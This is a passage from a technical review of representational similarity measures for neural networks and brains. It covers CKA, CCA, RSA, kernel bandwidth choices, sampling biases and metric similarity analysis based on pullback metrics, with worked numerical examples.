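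The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) multiplies the matching entries of two centred kernel matrices, K and L, and adds up the products:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

Statisticians introduced it as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With linear kernels, it equals the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one representation and every unit in the other. CKA divides it by the value each representation has with itself:

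CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

For valid kernels the result lies between 0 and 1. Linear CKA ignores rotations, reflections, shifts and overall rescaling.

The centred values on line A are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying them by the five activations of unit 1 on arc B and summing the products gives −1.50, and the same calculation for unit 2 gives −2.60. The squares of these sums add up to 9.02. After taking the square roots in the formula, the corresponding totals are 10 for A with itself and 2.06 for B with itself. Linear CKA between the line and the arc is therefore 9.02 ÷ (10 × 2.06), or 0.44.

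The fold causes much of the disagreement. The two ends are the least similar pair on the line, with a centred similarity of −4, but the most similar pair on the arc, with 0.25. The score would be below 1 even without the fold, because A varies in one direction and B in two. For example, if B had two uncorrelated units of equal variance and one of them matched A perfectly, linear CKA would be 0.71.

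Linear CKA also depends on the choice of inputs. It rises to 0.70 when inputs are packed densely along the same line and arc, mainly because the endpoints no longer make up two-fifths of the data.

### Why CKA replaced canonical correlation

Before CKA, many researchers compared layers using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the units in each layer so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations or their squares. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change the result.

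Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues argued against this invariance in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Besides the problem of layers with more units than inputs, they objected that CCA ignores how much a layer varies in each direction. Networks trained from different random weights tend to share their directions of greatest variance, but CCA scores two networks that match only in those directions the same as two that match only in the directions of least variance.

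They also proposed a test. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, each layer of one should be most similar to the same layer of the other. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure found the right layer:

| Measure | Correct layer found |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
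| CCA after dropping low-variance directions, best version | 15.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear HSIC, without normalisation | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Gaussian-kernel CKA, narrow to wide | 80.6% to 99.3% |

The difference between HSIC and CKA comes entirely from the normalisation. Without it, a layer with large activations can outscore the correct one.

Using CKA, Kornblith and colleagues also found that in a network eight times as deep as the original, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last. They confirmed the problem without CKA by training a classifier on each layer in turn. The classifiers did not improve past a point less than halfway through the network, so the later layers were adding little.

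The layer-matching result was less clear-cut for Transformers, the architecture behind most language models. For Transformers, every measure found the right layer more often than chance, and squared CCA was among those that did slightly better. The test also assumes that corresponding layers should match best, which is reasonable for identical architectures but gives little guidance on how to compare a network with a brain.

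### A few directions dominate

Let λᵢ be the variance of one layer along its i-th main direction, up to a constant, and uᵢ the pattern of its activity across the inputs in that direction, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for the other layer. Kornblith and colleagues show that

linear CKA = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Squared CCA has the same form with all the variances set to 1. CKA weights high-variance directions heavily because it multiplies the two layers' variances. Suppose two layers share one direction with a variance of 100, and each also has 50 directions of its own with a variance of 1. The shared direction holds two-thirds of each layer's variance, but linear CKA is 10,000 ÷ 10,050, or 0.995. Squared CCA is about 0.02, because only one direction in 51 matches.

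As with whitening, the better choice depends on what the weak directions contain. If they carry distinctions that the network needs for its task, CKA leaves out nearly all of the difference. *Dogs aren’t Cars* identifies a common case in vision models. When images span many categories, differences between categories dominate CKA, and agreement about individual images within a category barely affects it.

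Because of the same weighting, a few inputs can determine the score. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) report in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that Davari and colleagues showed that shifting a subset of the activation vectors can raise or lower CKA almost arbitrarily without changing what the network does.

Shifting some inputs can lower linear CKA sharply without making the classes any harder to separate. Suppose 1,000 inputs are spread equally over 10 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and a linear classifier divides them into two classes. If a random half of the inputs shift by 10 in a direction parallel to the classifier's boundary, none of them cross it, so the classes remain exactly as separable as before. But by the formula, linear CKA between the original and shifted representations is about 0.12,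 because the variance in that direction is now 26 times the variance in each of the others. Moving just one input by 100 in such a direction lowers CKA to about 0.28, and CKA approaches 0.003 as that input moves farther.

The low CKA scores in these cases are accurate in one sense, since the moved inputs are far from where they were and a later layer could easily detect the shift. But they are not evidence that the classifier has lost information.

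### Equivalence with RSA

Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, shows that CKA and RSA are largely the same method once RSA includes centring. The derivation is short. The squared Euclidean distance between two inputs is

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ,

where K is the linear kernel matrix. The first term is constant along each row and the second along each column, so centring removes both and leaves HDH = −2HKH. The factor of −2 appears in both representations and cancels when their matrices are compared by cosine. Linear CKA is therefore the cosine between two centred matrices of squared Euclidean distances.

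Centring makes a large difference in the example. The squared distances on line A and arc B have a Pearson correlation of 0.06, an uncentred cosine of 0.68 and a centred cosine of 0.44. RSA and CKA scores may therefore differ even if they are computed from the same distances.

One argument for centring is that it gives the score a meaningful zero. If three inputs lie at 1, −1 and 0 in one representation and at 1, 1 and −2 in another, the two sets of values are uncorrelated and linear CKA is 0, but the uncentred cosine between the squared distances is 1/3. Williams (2025) reports in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives an uncentred score below 1/3. Whether centring is always desirable remains open.

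Because of this equivalence, linear CKA has the same limitation on curved data as RSA with Euclidean distances. Both depend only on straight-line distances between points, so switching from one to the other does not make a comparison more sensitive to distance along the manifold.

### CKA as agreement between readouts

The argument for straight-line distance is largely that it reflects what a later layer can read out. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) makes this connection exact for linear CKA.

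Let X be a centred table of activations for n inputs, and let z be a list of n target values, one for each input. A linear readout with weights w produces the outputs Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose w to make the outputs match the target while keeping the weights small, by maximising

(1/n) zᵀXw − (b/2)‖w‖²,

where b sets the cost of large weights. The best weights are Xᵀz/(bn), so the outputs are XXᵀz/(bn), which is the kernel matrix times the target, up to a constant. For a second representation with kernel matrix L, the outputs are proportional to Lz. The agreement between the two readouts is the inner product of Kz and Lz. Averaged over random targets whose values for different inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, this equals tr(KL). Normalising it gives linear CKA.

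Penalizing large outputs instead of large weights turns the average agreement into squared CCA. The choice between the two measures therefore depends partly on what limits a readout. If connection strength is limited, as it may be in a brain, directions with high variance are easier to use, so it makes sense for them to count for more.

The average covers every possible target, including many that no system would need. When the target is the input's value, the readouts from line A and arc B have outputs that correlate at 0.81, compared with the overall score of 0.44. The average is lower because B supports readouts that A does not. For example, if the target is 1 for input 2 and 0 for the rest, the best readout from A gives the same output for every input, since input 2 lies in the middle of the line, while the readout from B responds most to input 2. Harvey and colleagues suggest testing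 hypotheses about a particular variable by computing the agreement for that target alone.

They also show that, after suitable normalisation, a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between these readouts. The reverse holds only if the difference between the two kernel matrices is concentrated in a few directions, so the Procrustes distance between two representations can be large even when they support similar readouts on average.

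### The Gaussian kernel and its bandwidth

The usual nonlinear choice is the Gaussian kernel, also called the radial basis function or RBF kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²))

The Gaussian (RBF) kernel equals 1 when two vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between the inputs' vectors, so that rescaling a representation doesn't change the score.

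CKA with a Gaussian kernel approaches linear CKA as the bandwidth σ grows. When σ is much larger than all the distances, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖x − y‖²/(2σ²). Centring removes the 1 and leaves the squared distances, which are then equivalent to the linear kernel. Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025, *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*) attribute the theorem to Alvarez and warn that a Gaussian kernel with an untuned bandwidth may therefore have the same problems as a linear one.

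A small bandwidth concentrates the comparison on near neighbours. The table shows whether this solves the problem of curvature for arc B. The last column is a control that compares line A with a reordered copy, with inputs 0 to 4 at positions 1, 3, 0, 2 and 4, so that no original neighbours remain adjacent.

| Bandwidth, as a share of the median distance | Similarity of neighbours in B | Similarity of the ends of B | CKA, line and arc | CKA, line and shuffled line |
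|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (linear CKA) | – | – | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two ends of the arc are still the most similar pair at every bandwidth, because the Gaussian kernel depends only on Euclidean distance and always decreases with it. Shrinking the bandwidth pushes the similarity of distant pairs toward zero, but it does not make the kernel measure distance along the arc.

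CKA between the line and the arc rises anyway. At a bandwidth of 0.5, some of the rise reflects real agreement, since the line and the arc share four pairs of neighbours and the shuffled line scores much lower. At 0.2, the score no longer measures agreement, because each input is similar only to itself. Both kernel matrices are then almost the identity matrix, and any two representations with distinct inputs would score close to 1. A high score at a small bandwidth therefore needs a control such as the shuffled line.

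Small bandwidths are more useful when inputs are dense. With a hundred inputs along the arc, neighbours are about 0.04 apart and the ends are still 0.764 apart. A bandwidth of 0.1 would keep neighbours similar and reduce the similarity between the ends to almost nothing. But other distant pairs would also have almost no similarity, so the kernel still wouldn't show that the ends are the farthest apart along the arc.

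Williams points out that Gaussian CKA is closely related to topological RSA. After the Gaussian kernel transforms two inputs, the squared distance between them is 2 − 2k(x, y), which rises with their original Euclidean distance and levels off at 2. The bandwidth plays much the same role as the upper threshold in topological RSA.

### Kernels from geodesic distances

Geodesic distance can also replace Euclidean distance, either in the formula that turns squared distances into similarities, K = −½HDH, or in the Gaussian kernel. If the geodesic distances along arc B are exact, they equal the distances along line A, so the kernel is valid and CKA is 1.

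It can fail on other manifolds, even with perfect distances. Suppose four inputs are evenly spaced around a ring of length 4, so that neighbours are 1 apart and opposite inputs are 2 apart. Inputs 2 and 4 are then each halfway between inputs 1 and 3. In a flat space two points have only one midpoint, so inputs 2 and 4 would have to coincide, but they are 2 apart. No set of vectors can have these distances. The same contradiction appears in the kernel matrix, where the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 give a total of −4 for what should be the squared length of a vector, which can't be negative.

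Putting the same distances into a Gaussian kernel doesn't reliably fix the problem. With a bandwidth of 1, those weights still give a total of about −0.31. A bandwidth of 0.5 makes the matrix valid for these four inputs.

A researcher can compute CKA from an invalid kernel matrix, but the score then no longer measures agreement between readouts and may fall below 0. Topological RSA avoids this problem because a dissimilarity matrix doesn't have to be a valid kernel matrix.

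Islam and colleagues use a similarity function that follows the manifold more closely but is not a valid kernel. Their method, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), bases its similarities on UMAP, a program for visualising high-dimensional data. For each input, MKA finds the k nearest neighbours and gives every other input a similarity of zero. Among the neighbours, similarity decreases with distance, at a rate chosen so that every row of the similarity matrix has the same total. This prevents inputs in sparse regions from having less influence than inputs in dense ones. The matrix need not be symmetric, because one input can be among another's nearest neighbours without the reverse being true.

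MKA picks neighbours by ordinary distance and discards long distances instead of correcting them, so it does not measure distance along the manifold. On the five inputs of arc B, it would still make input 4 the nearest neighbour of input 0.

Islam and colleagues compared MKA with several alternatives on shapes with a known answer:

- They sampled 1,000 points from a spiral (a two-dimensional Swiss roll) and from an S-shaped curve, both of which are bent versions of a line. CKA with the median distance as its bandwidth gave a low score, and gave higher scores when they distorted the S until it overlapped itself. MKA scored the undistorted pair highest. So did CKA with a small bandwidth, and CKA restricted to nearest neighbours.
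- They merged five concentric rings one at a time and checked whether similarity to the original fell at each step. CKA with the median bandwidth failed. MKA succeeded for every number of neighbours they tried, while CKA restricted to nearest neighbours succeeded only with few.
- Following Davari and colleagues, they moved two clouds of points apart. CKA fell as the distance grew, even with a smaller bandwidth, while MKA settled at a high constant value.

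A small bandwidth or a simple restriction to neighbours also worked for the spiral, so MKA's main advantage there is that it needs less tuning. The result for the two clouds is harder to judge. Islam and colleagues count the high score as correct because the connections within each cloud stay the same, but a researcher measuring the distance between two categories would want the score to change.

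On a benchmark of trained networks, MKA had the best average rank for vision models, ordinary CKA was clearly best for language models, and the neighbour-based measures performed about equally well on networks that process graphs.

### Too few inputs

The usual estimate of CKA is too high when there are few inputs relative to the number of units. Suppose two unrelated layers each have d units, and every activation is an independent Gaussian with variance 1. Each diagonal entry of a layer's linear kernel matrix is the squared length of one input's activation vector, which is close to d. The off-diagonal entries average zero, and their squares average d.

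When the two matrices are multiplied entry by entry, the n diagonal entries contribute about nd², and the other products cancel. When one matrix is multiplied by itself, the diagonal again contributes nd², and the remaining entries, roughly n² of them, contribute n²d. Ignoring the small effect of centring, this gives

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (d + n) = r / (1 + r), where r = d/n.

Two layers of pure noise score about 0.5 on CKA when they have as many units as inputs, and 0.99 with 10,000 units and 100 inputs. This bias comes from the diagonal of the kernel matrices, which compares each input with itself.

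Brain recordings often fall into this range. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with fMRI and magnetoencephalography recordings of people looking at pictures of objects. The ordinary estimate rose through the layers of both networks, as though later layers matched the brain better. It rose in almost the same way after they shuffled the brain responses so that the responses no longer matched the pictures. For magnetoencephalography, the real and shuffled scores were equal.

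The debiased estimate sets the diagonals of K and L to zero, giving K̃ and L̃, and adjusts the centring to match:

HSIC = [tr(K̃L̃) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK̃L̃1) / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

Putting this into the CKA formula gives a score that can be negative. In Murphy and colleagues' data, the score was zero for random and shuffled responses and for the real magnetoencephalography responses, but slightly positive for the real fMRI responses. Researchers can also calibrate the score directly by shuffling, which matters for claims that large models are converging.

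The correction removes bias on average over random samples of inputs, but it doesn't necessarily improve a particular estimate. For the line and the arc, the debiased score is 0.21, which is further from the densely sampled value of 0.70 than the ordinary estimate of 0.44. This example uses only five inputs, and they are evenly spaced rather than random.

### Too few neurons

Recording only some of a brain area's neurons causes a bias in the opposite direction. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that the debiased CKA estimate is then too low on average. Its denominator is too large because it compares each sample of neurons with itself, while the numerator compares different neurons from two systems.

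If the two systems have effective dimensionalities γ₁ and γ₂, and the experimenter records Q₁ and Q₂ neurons, the estimate is the true CKA multiplied by roughly

1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂)).

Effective dimensionality here is the participation ratio, which equals the number of directions if all have the same variance and is lower if a few dominate. With 200 neurons recorded from each of two identical systems of dimensionality 300, the expected score is about 0.40 instead of 1. Brain areas can differ in dimensionality, so the bias can also change which area seems most similar to a model. Chun and colleagues correct the bias by leaving out the products that pair a neuron with itself, much as the earlier correction leaves out those that pair an input with itself.

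A small bias remains, because CKA is a ratio, and the ratio of two unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists, and propose estimating a distance instead:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 HSIC(K, L)

Each kernel matrix is divided by its number of neurons. CKD² is a sum of three terms, so adding unbiased estimates of those terms gives an unbiased estimate of CKD². With M inputs and N₁ and N₂ neurons, let ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂. The variance of the estimate is at most a constant times (CKD² × ε + ε²). This rate does not depend on the complexity of the stimuli, so natural images need not require far more data than simple patterns.

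The bound also implies that once M is much larger than the number of neurons, adding more inputs barely reduces ε, so Xiong and colleagues recommend keeping the two roughly equal. Their recordings from macaque visual cortex showed the same pattern. One presentation of each stimulus is enough for an unbiased estimate if noise is independent across neurons, and two are enough if it is correlated.

CKD lacks the normalisation that made CKA so successful at matching layers. Doubling every activation in a representation quadruples its kernel matrix, so the CKD between the original and the doubled copy is three times the norm of the original's centred kernel matrix, while their CKA is 1. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and don't present CKD as a generally better measure.

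### Same function, different score

Even without sampling error, linear CKA can be low for networks that solve a task in the same way. Activity that is irrelevant to the task, which *Contravariance Theory* identifies as a cause of misleading RSA scores, can lower CKA too. Suppose two networks share a set of task-relevant activations with centred kernel matrix T, and each also has activity that never affects its output. If the kernel matrices of this extra activity have norm s and are orthogonal to each other and to T, then

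CKA = ‖T‖² / (‖T‖² + s²).

When s is three times ‖T‖, CKA is 0.1, and it approaches 0 as s grows.

High scores are not reliable evidence of a shared mechanism either. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and added a training objective that changed how the units were organised into functional groups. CKA, RSA and a Procrustes score did not change significantly, although the networks differed in how their units were connected and which units contributed to their decisions.

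## Comparing how networks stretch their inputs

The measures described so far start from a finite set of activation vectors. To estimate distances along a manifold from these vectors, a researcher has to join samples into long paths, as Isomap does, and a single false link can distort the lengths of many paths. A researcher who also has the network can avoid long paths by measuring how much the network stretches small changes around each input.

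### The pullback metric

Suppose that m coordinates describe each input, such as the position and orientation of an object in a picture. Let φ(p) be a layer's activation vector for the input with coordinates p. The Jacobian J at p is a table of the rates at which each unit's activity changes with each coordinate, with one row per unit and one column per coordinate. A small step v in the coordinates moves the activation vector by about Jv, which has length

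√((Jv)ᵀ(Jv)) = √(vᵀ JᵀJ v).

The matrix G = JᵀJ is the layer's pullback metric, which gives the length in activation space of a small step in the input. Yu and colleagues' decoder metric is built the same way, but for the map from activations to outputs.

Each diagonal entry of G is the square of the speed at which the activation vector moves as one coordinate changes. Each off-diagonal entry shows whether two coordinates move the vector in related directions. It is zero when those directions are at right angles (*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, 2025).

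G has one row and one column per input coordinate, so two networks with different numbers of units still have matrices of the same size. Rotating the activation vectors by a matrix Q replaces J with QJ and leaves G unchanged, because JᵀQᵀQJ = JᵀJ. Bending the manifold without stretching it also leaves G unchanged. On line A, φ(t) = (t, 0), so J is the column (1, 0) and G is 1. On arc B, with radius R,

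φ(t) = (R cos(t/R), R sin(t/R)), J = (−sin(t/R), cos(t/R)),

and G is again 1 for every input. The line and the arc therefore have the same intrinsic geometry. No short circuit can affect this result, because the calculation never links one input to another.

Researchers have mostly used the pullback metric to study one network at a time. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, calculated √(det G), the factor by which a layer enlarges a small area of input space. In very wide networks with random weights, this factor depends only on an input's distance from the origin. Training breaks this symmetry by enlarging areas near decision boundaries, where the network's predicted class changes. They found this in two-dimensional toy tasks and in image classifiers, and also found area expansion in a network trained without labels.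 *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) gives a one-dimensional example, in which a network classifies points on a circle and stretches the circle around its decision boundaries.

### Metric similarity analysis

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino use the pullback metric to compare two networks that receive the same inputs. Let G and G′ be the networks' pullback metrics at one input. For a small step v, the ratio vᵀGv / vᵀG′v compares the squared lengths that the two networks give it. The largest and smallest values of this ratio over all directions are the largest and smallest generalised eigenvalues, which are the numbers λ that satisfy

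Gv = λG′v

for some nonzero v. The spectral ratio distance is

d(G, G′) = 1 − √(λ_min / λ_max).

If G = diag(4, 1) and G′ is the identity matrix, the generalised eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so the distance is 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. The first network doubles the length of steps along the first coordinate and leaves steps along the second unchanged, while the other network leaves both unchanged. If the other network instead doubled only the second coordinate, the eigenvalues would be 4 and 1/4, and the distance would rise to 0.75.

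Metric similarity analysis (MSA) averages this distance over the inputs. The result lies between 0 and 1, and subtracting it from 1 gives a similarity. Neither value depends on how the experimenter describes the inputs. For example, switching from degrees to radians changes both matrices in the same way and leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

### Procrustes alignment and two pairs of sheets

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino contrast MSA with Procrustes alignment. Let X and Y be two centred tables of activations with one row per input. The squared Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖² over all rotations and reflections Q. Expanding the square gives ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² minus twice an overlap that depends on Q. The largest possible overlap is the sum of the singular values σᵢ of XᵀY, so

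d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

This last formula works even if the networks have different numbers of units. Khosla and Williams note that the distance obeys the triangle inequality. It depends on the overall scale of the activations. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) contrasts it with an angular version that is unaffected by scale. The cosine of the angular distance is (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / (‖X‖‖Y‖), and its square is the share of variance that Procrustes alignment explains when it may also rescale one table.

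For line A and arc B, this share is 9.02 ÷ (10 × 2.91), or 0.31. The best linear readout from the arc explained 65% of the variance in the inputs' values because it could leave out the arc's second direction. A rotation has to keep that direction, even though the line doesn't vary along it.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino illustrate the difference between the two methods using sheets with two input coordinates. In the first pair, one network lays the inputs out on a flat rectangle and the other rolls the rectangle through one full turn of a Swiss roll. Equal steps in the input cover equal lengths along the roll, so G is the identity matrix everywhere on both sheets. The MSA distance is therefore zero, but the Procrustes similarity is low. This roll never passes through itself, unlike the sheet wrapped repeatedly around a cylinder.

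The second pair has high Procrustes similarity and low MSA similarity. Both networks map the inputs onto the same flat rectangle, but one of them twists the interior. Points near the centre rotate about it by almost one radian and move outwards by almost 60%, and both effects vanish at the edges. Most inputs stay fairly close to their original positions, but the twist stretches and shears the sheet between the centre and the edges.

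The two rectangles are identical as surfaces but differ in where each input lies. MSA compares the local spacing of corresponding inputs, so two manifolds of the same shape can have a large MSA distance.

### Rich and lazy networks

Networks can learn the same task in different ways depending on the size of their initial weights. With small initial weights, a network tends to learn features suited to the task (the rich regime), while with large ones it tends to stay close to its random starting point (the lazy regime). Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino used this known difference to test their method.

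In one experiment, networks with one hidden layer of 500 units learned to sort points in a disc into equal wedges. A fixed linear map first spread each point's two coordinates over 100 input values. The initial weights were 100 times as widely spread in the lazy networks as in the rich ones. After training, rich and lazy networks were nearly identical as measured by Procrustes alignment. Their similarity as measured by MSA was low compared with that of networks in the same regime that differed only in their random seed.

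Most of the MSA distance came from inputs near the boundaries between wedges. The rich networks stretched the sheet there and packed points together near the class centres, whereas the lazy networks kept most of their initial irregular stretching.

A further test compared networks that differed in regime (rich or lazy), number of classes (five or two), random seed, or several of these. MSA similarity fell in fairly even steps as more of them differed, while the other methods gave pairs of one rich and one lazy network only slightly lower scores. But Procrustes alignment, RSA and CKA with a nonlinear kernel ranked the pairs of networks in exactly the same order as MSA. Canonical correlation analysis agreed less well, with a rank correlation of 0.74. The experiment shows that MSA spreads the scores out more, which makes them easier to read, but not that measures based on straight-line distance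 miss the differences between networks.

Part of the distance between rich and lazy networks could also come from differences in their starting weights. The units apply the tanh function, which is almost linear for small values, so a network with small weights begins with a G close to a multiple of the identity. Large weights push units towards their limits of 1 and −1 in random places, which makes G irregular before any training. Comparing each network with its own untrained state gives better evidence that MSA tracks learning, because the rich networks changed a great deal and the lazy ones very little.

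### Memory networks and a diffusion model

The second experiment compared recurrent neural networks (RNNs), whose units feed back into each other through a nonlinear function, with state-space models (SSMs), made here of two linear systems joined by a nonlinear step. Each network received two angles one after the other, held them through a delay of variable length and then reproduced them in order. Pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, so the inputs again have two coordinates.

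Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino first compared each network with itself at different moments. The RNN's intrinsic geometry stayed similar throughout the delay, but the SSM's changed. They suggest this is because linear dynamics can't hold a torus of stable memory states. A linear system can instead preserve the memory by rotating it through activation space, which may shear the torus.

They then compared the trained and untrained networks, treating time as a third coordinate. MSA grouped networks of the same kind across random seeds and separated trained from untrained ones. Under RSA, a trained RNN was as similar to an untrained SSM as to a trained one. Under dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how activity evolves rather than how it is arranged, untrained RNNs were most similar to trained SSMs. The rank correlation between MSA and each of these methods was 0.8, so here their rankings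 did differ. MSA had the advantage of combining information about arrangement and change over time, whereas the other two each used mainly one.

The third application was to Stable Diffusion XL, a model that turns noise into images guided by a text prompt. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino interpolated between the numerical encodings of four prompts to get a two-dimensional sheet of inputs. Each point on the sheet produces a distribution of images, so they replaced G with the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly a small change in the prompt alters that distribution. Similarity to the unguided model changed systematically as they strengthened the guidance. They present this mainly as a demonstration that the method works on large models.

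### Changes of scale

Changing the scale at a single input does not affect the spectral ratio. If one network stretches the neighbourhood of an input ten times as much as another in every direction, all the eigenvalues are equal and the distance there is 0. The distance is also 0 between a globe and a Mercator map, which preserves angles but makes Greenland look far too large.

On a one-dimensional manifold there is only one eigenvalue, so the spectral ratio distance is always 0. MSA gives the right answer for line A and arc B, but it would give the same answer if the arc stretched the gap between inputs 1 and 2 a hundredfold. It also could not detect the stretching of a circle around decision boundaries. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino acknowledge that MSA is not informative in one dimension. The twisted rectangle shows the same problem in two dimensions. At its centre, the map is a rotation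 combined with a 60% enlargement, so the spectral ratio distance from the untwisted sheet is 0 there, even though areas are 2.56 times as large.

Other distances between the matrices do respond to scale, such as the affine-invariant Riemannian distance, √(Σ (ln λᵢ)²), which uses every generalised eigenvalue. The table compares it with the spectral ratio and the magnification √(det G) for the case where the second network's matrix is the identity.

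| First network's G | Effect on small steps | Spectral ratio distance | Affine-invariant distance | Magnification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| diag(4, 1) | doubled in one direction | 0.5 | 1.39 | 2 |
| diag(4, 4) | doubled in both directions | 0 | 1.96 | 4 |
| diag(4, 1/4) | doubled in one, halved in the other | 0.75 | 1.96 | 1 |
| 4 (one coordinate) | doubled | 0 | 1.39 | 2 |

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino chose the spectral ratio because it has an upper limit and doesn't depend on overall scale, and they note that MSA also works with the affine-invariant distance. A researcher could remove overall scale but keep local differences in scale by dividing each network's matrices by a single number, such as their average magnification, and then using the affine-invariant distance. Regions that one network magnifies more than its other regions would still affect the distance.

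The spectral ratio also depends only on the largest and smallest eigenvalues. With ten input coordinates, the distance is 0.5 whether one network doubles one coordinate or nine relative to the other. If one network discards a direction that the other keeps, λ_min falls to zero and the distance reaches its maximum of 1, however well the two agree otherwise. This matters for image classifiers, which are supposed to ignore many changes in their input.

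Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that with densely sampled inputs and a very narrow Gaussian kernel, CKA depends only on the two networks' pullback metrics. In this limit, the metrics diag(4, 4) and diag(4, 1/4) both have a similarity of 0.8 to the identity, so CKA detects magnification but can't distinguish it from stretching in one direction and squeezing in the other.

### Whether intrinsic geometry is the right target

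The results from the rich and lazy networks support Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's preference for intrinsic geometry in one task, where the interesting differences are in local stretching. But networks can differ in intrinsic geometry and still compute the same function. Suppose a layer has two units whose activities equal the two input coordinates, so G is the identity. Doubling the first unit's activity and halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged but changes G to diag(4, 1). The MSA distance between the two versions is 0.5.

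The pullback metric still uses Euclidean distance in activation space, but only over very short steps. Cain makes a similar point about a related matrix, which describes how changes to a network's weights move its activation vectors. Applying an invertible linear map D that the next layer undoes leaves the network's output unchanged, but it replaces the layer's Jacobian J with DJ and so changes the pullback metric from JᵀJ to JᵀDᵀDJ. As with cosine similarity, training need not produce such changes. Lengths measured at the network's output would not depend on D, but they would no longer describe the hidden layer. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino list the relationship between intrinsic geometry and outputs as an open question.

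The high Procrustes score for rich and lazy networks may also be informative. Harvey and colleagues' result on linear readouts implies that a later layer could use similar weights to extract much the same information from either network, even though the two stretch their inputs differently.

Comparing local stretching is better for studying how a system responds to small changes. Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers usually compare representations using natural images that are far apart, and that systems with similar overall arrangements can respond very differently to slight distortions of an image. They propose using Fisher information to compare these local sensitivities. However, Kriegeskorte and Wei's folded curves showed that local sensitivity doesn't determine whether distant inputs will be confused.

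### Functions and coordinates

MSA uses the derivatives of the network's function, so it can't be computed from a list of activation vectors alone. For brain recordings, an experimenter must first fit a smooth function to the responses, which usually takes dense sampling. RSA and CKA work with sparse samples. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino prove that, under certain conditions, the error in the MSA score is at most proportional to the error in the fitted function's derivatives. But a fit can match every activation closely and still have badly wrong derivatives, for example if it adds tiny, rapid ripples.

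The method also needs coordinates for the inputs. An experimenter who generates inputs from two chosen angles can use those angles, but nobody has a complete set of coordinates for natural photographs. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino therefore study small slices of the input space. For the image classifier ResNet18, they used another network to blend three photographs into a two-dimensional sheet of intermediate images, and found that the sheet's intrinsic geometry changed gradually from layer to layer. A sheet built from three other photographs could give a different result.

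### Riemannian distances between similarity matrices

*Using distance on the Riemannian manifold to compare representations in brain and models* (Shahbazi, Shirali and colleagues, 2020) also uses a Riemannian distance, but between tables of inner products rather than along a manifold of activation vectors. Each brain region or network layer has one table, which contains the inner products between its responses to every pair of inputs. The paper treats each table as a point in the curved space of all positive definite matrices and measures the length of the shortest path between two points. The formula is again the affine-invariant distance, with the eigenvalues of K⁻¹L for two tables K and L.

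MSA might apply this formula to a separate 2-by-2 matrix at every input, while Shahbazi and colleagues apply it once, to a matrix with a row and a column for each input. The entries of that matrix are ordinary inner products, so they depend on where the activation vectors lie in space, not on distances along a curve. The choice of distance between matrices can still change the conclusion. In Shahbazi and colleagues' example with three small matrices, the first is closer to the third by Euclidean distance (0.3, against 0.4 to the second) but closer to the second by Riemannian distance (0.75, against 1.40 to the third).

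In two sets of fMRI recordings, the Riemannian distance gave more consistent results within each person and distinguished brain regions better than the alternatives. Shahbazi and colleagues also repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on ten copies of an image classifier, using only ten photographs at a time, one from each category. The Riemannian distance found the corresponding layer significantly more often than CKA did. CKA is biased upward when there are few inputs, which may explain part of the gap.

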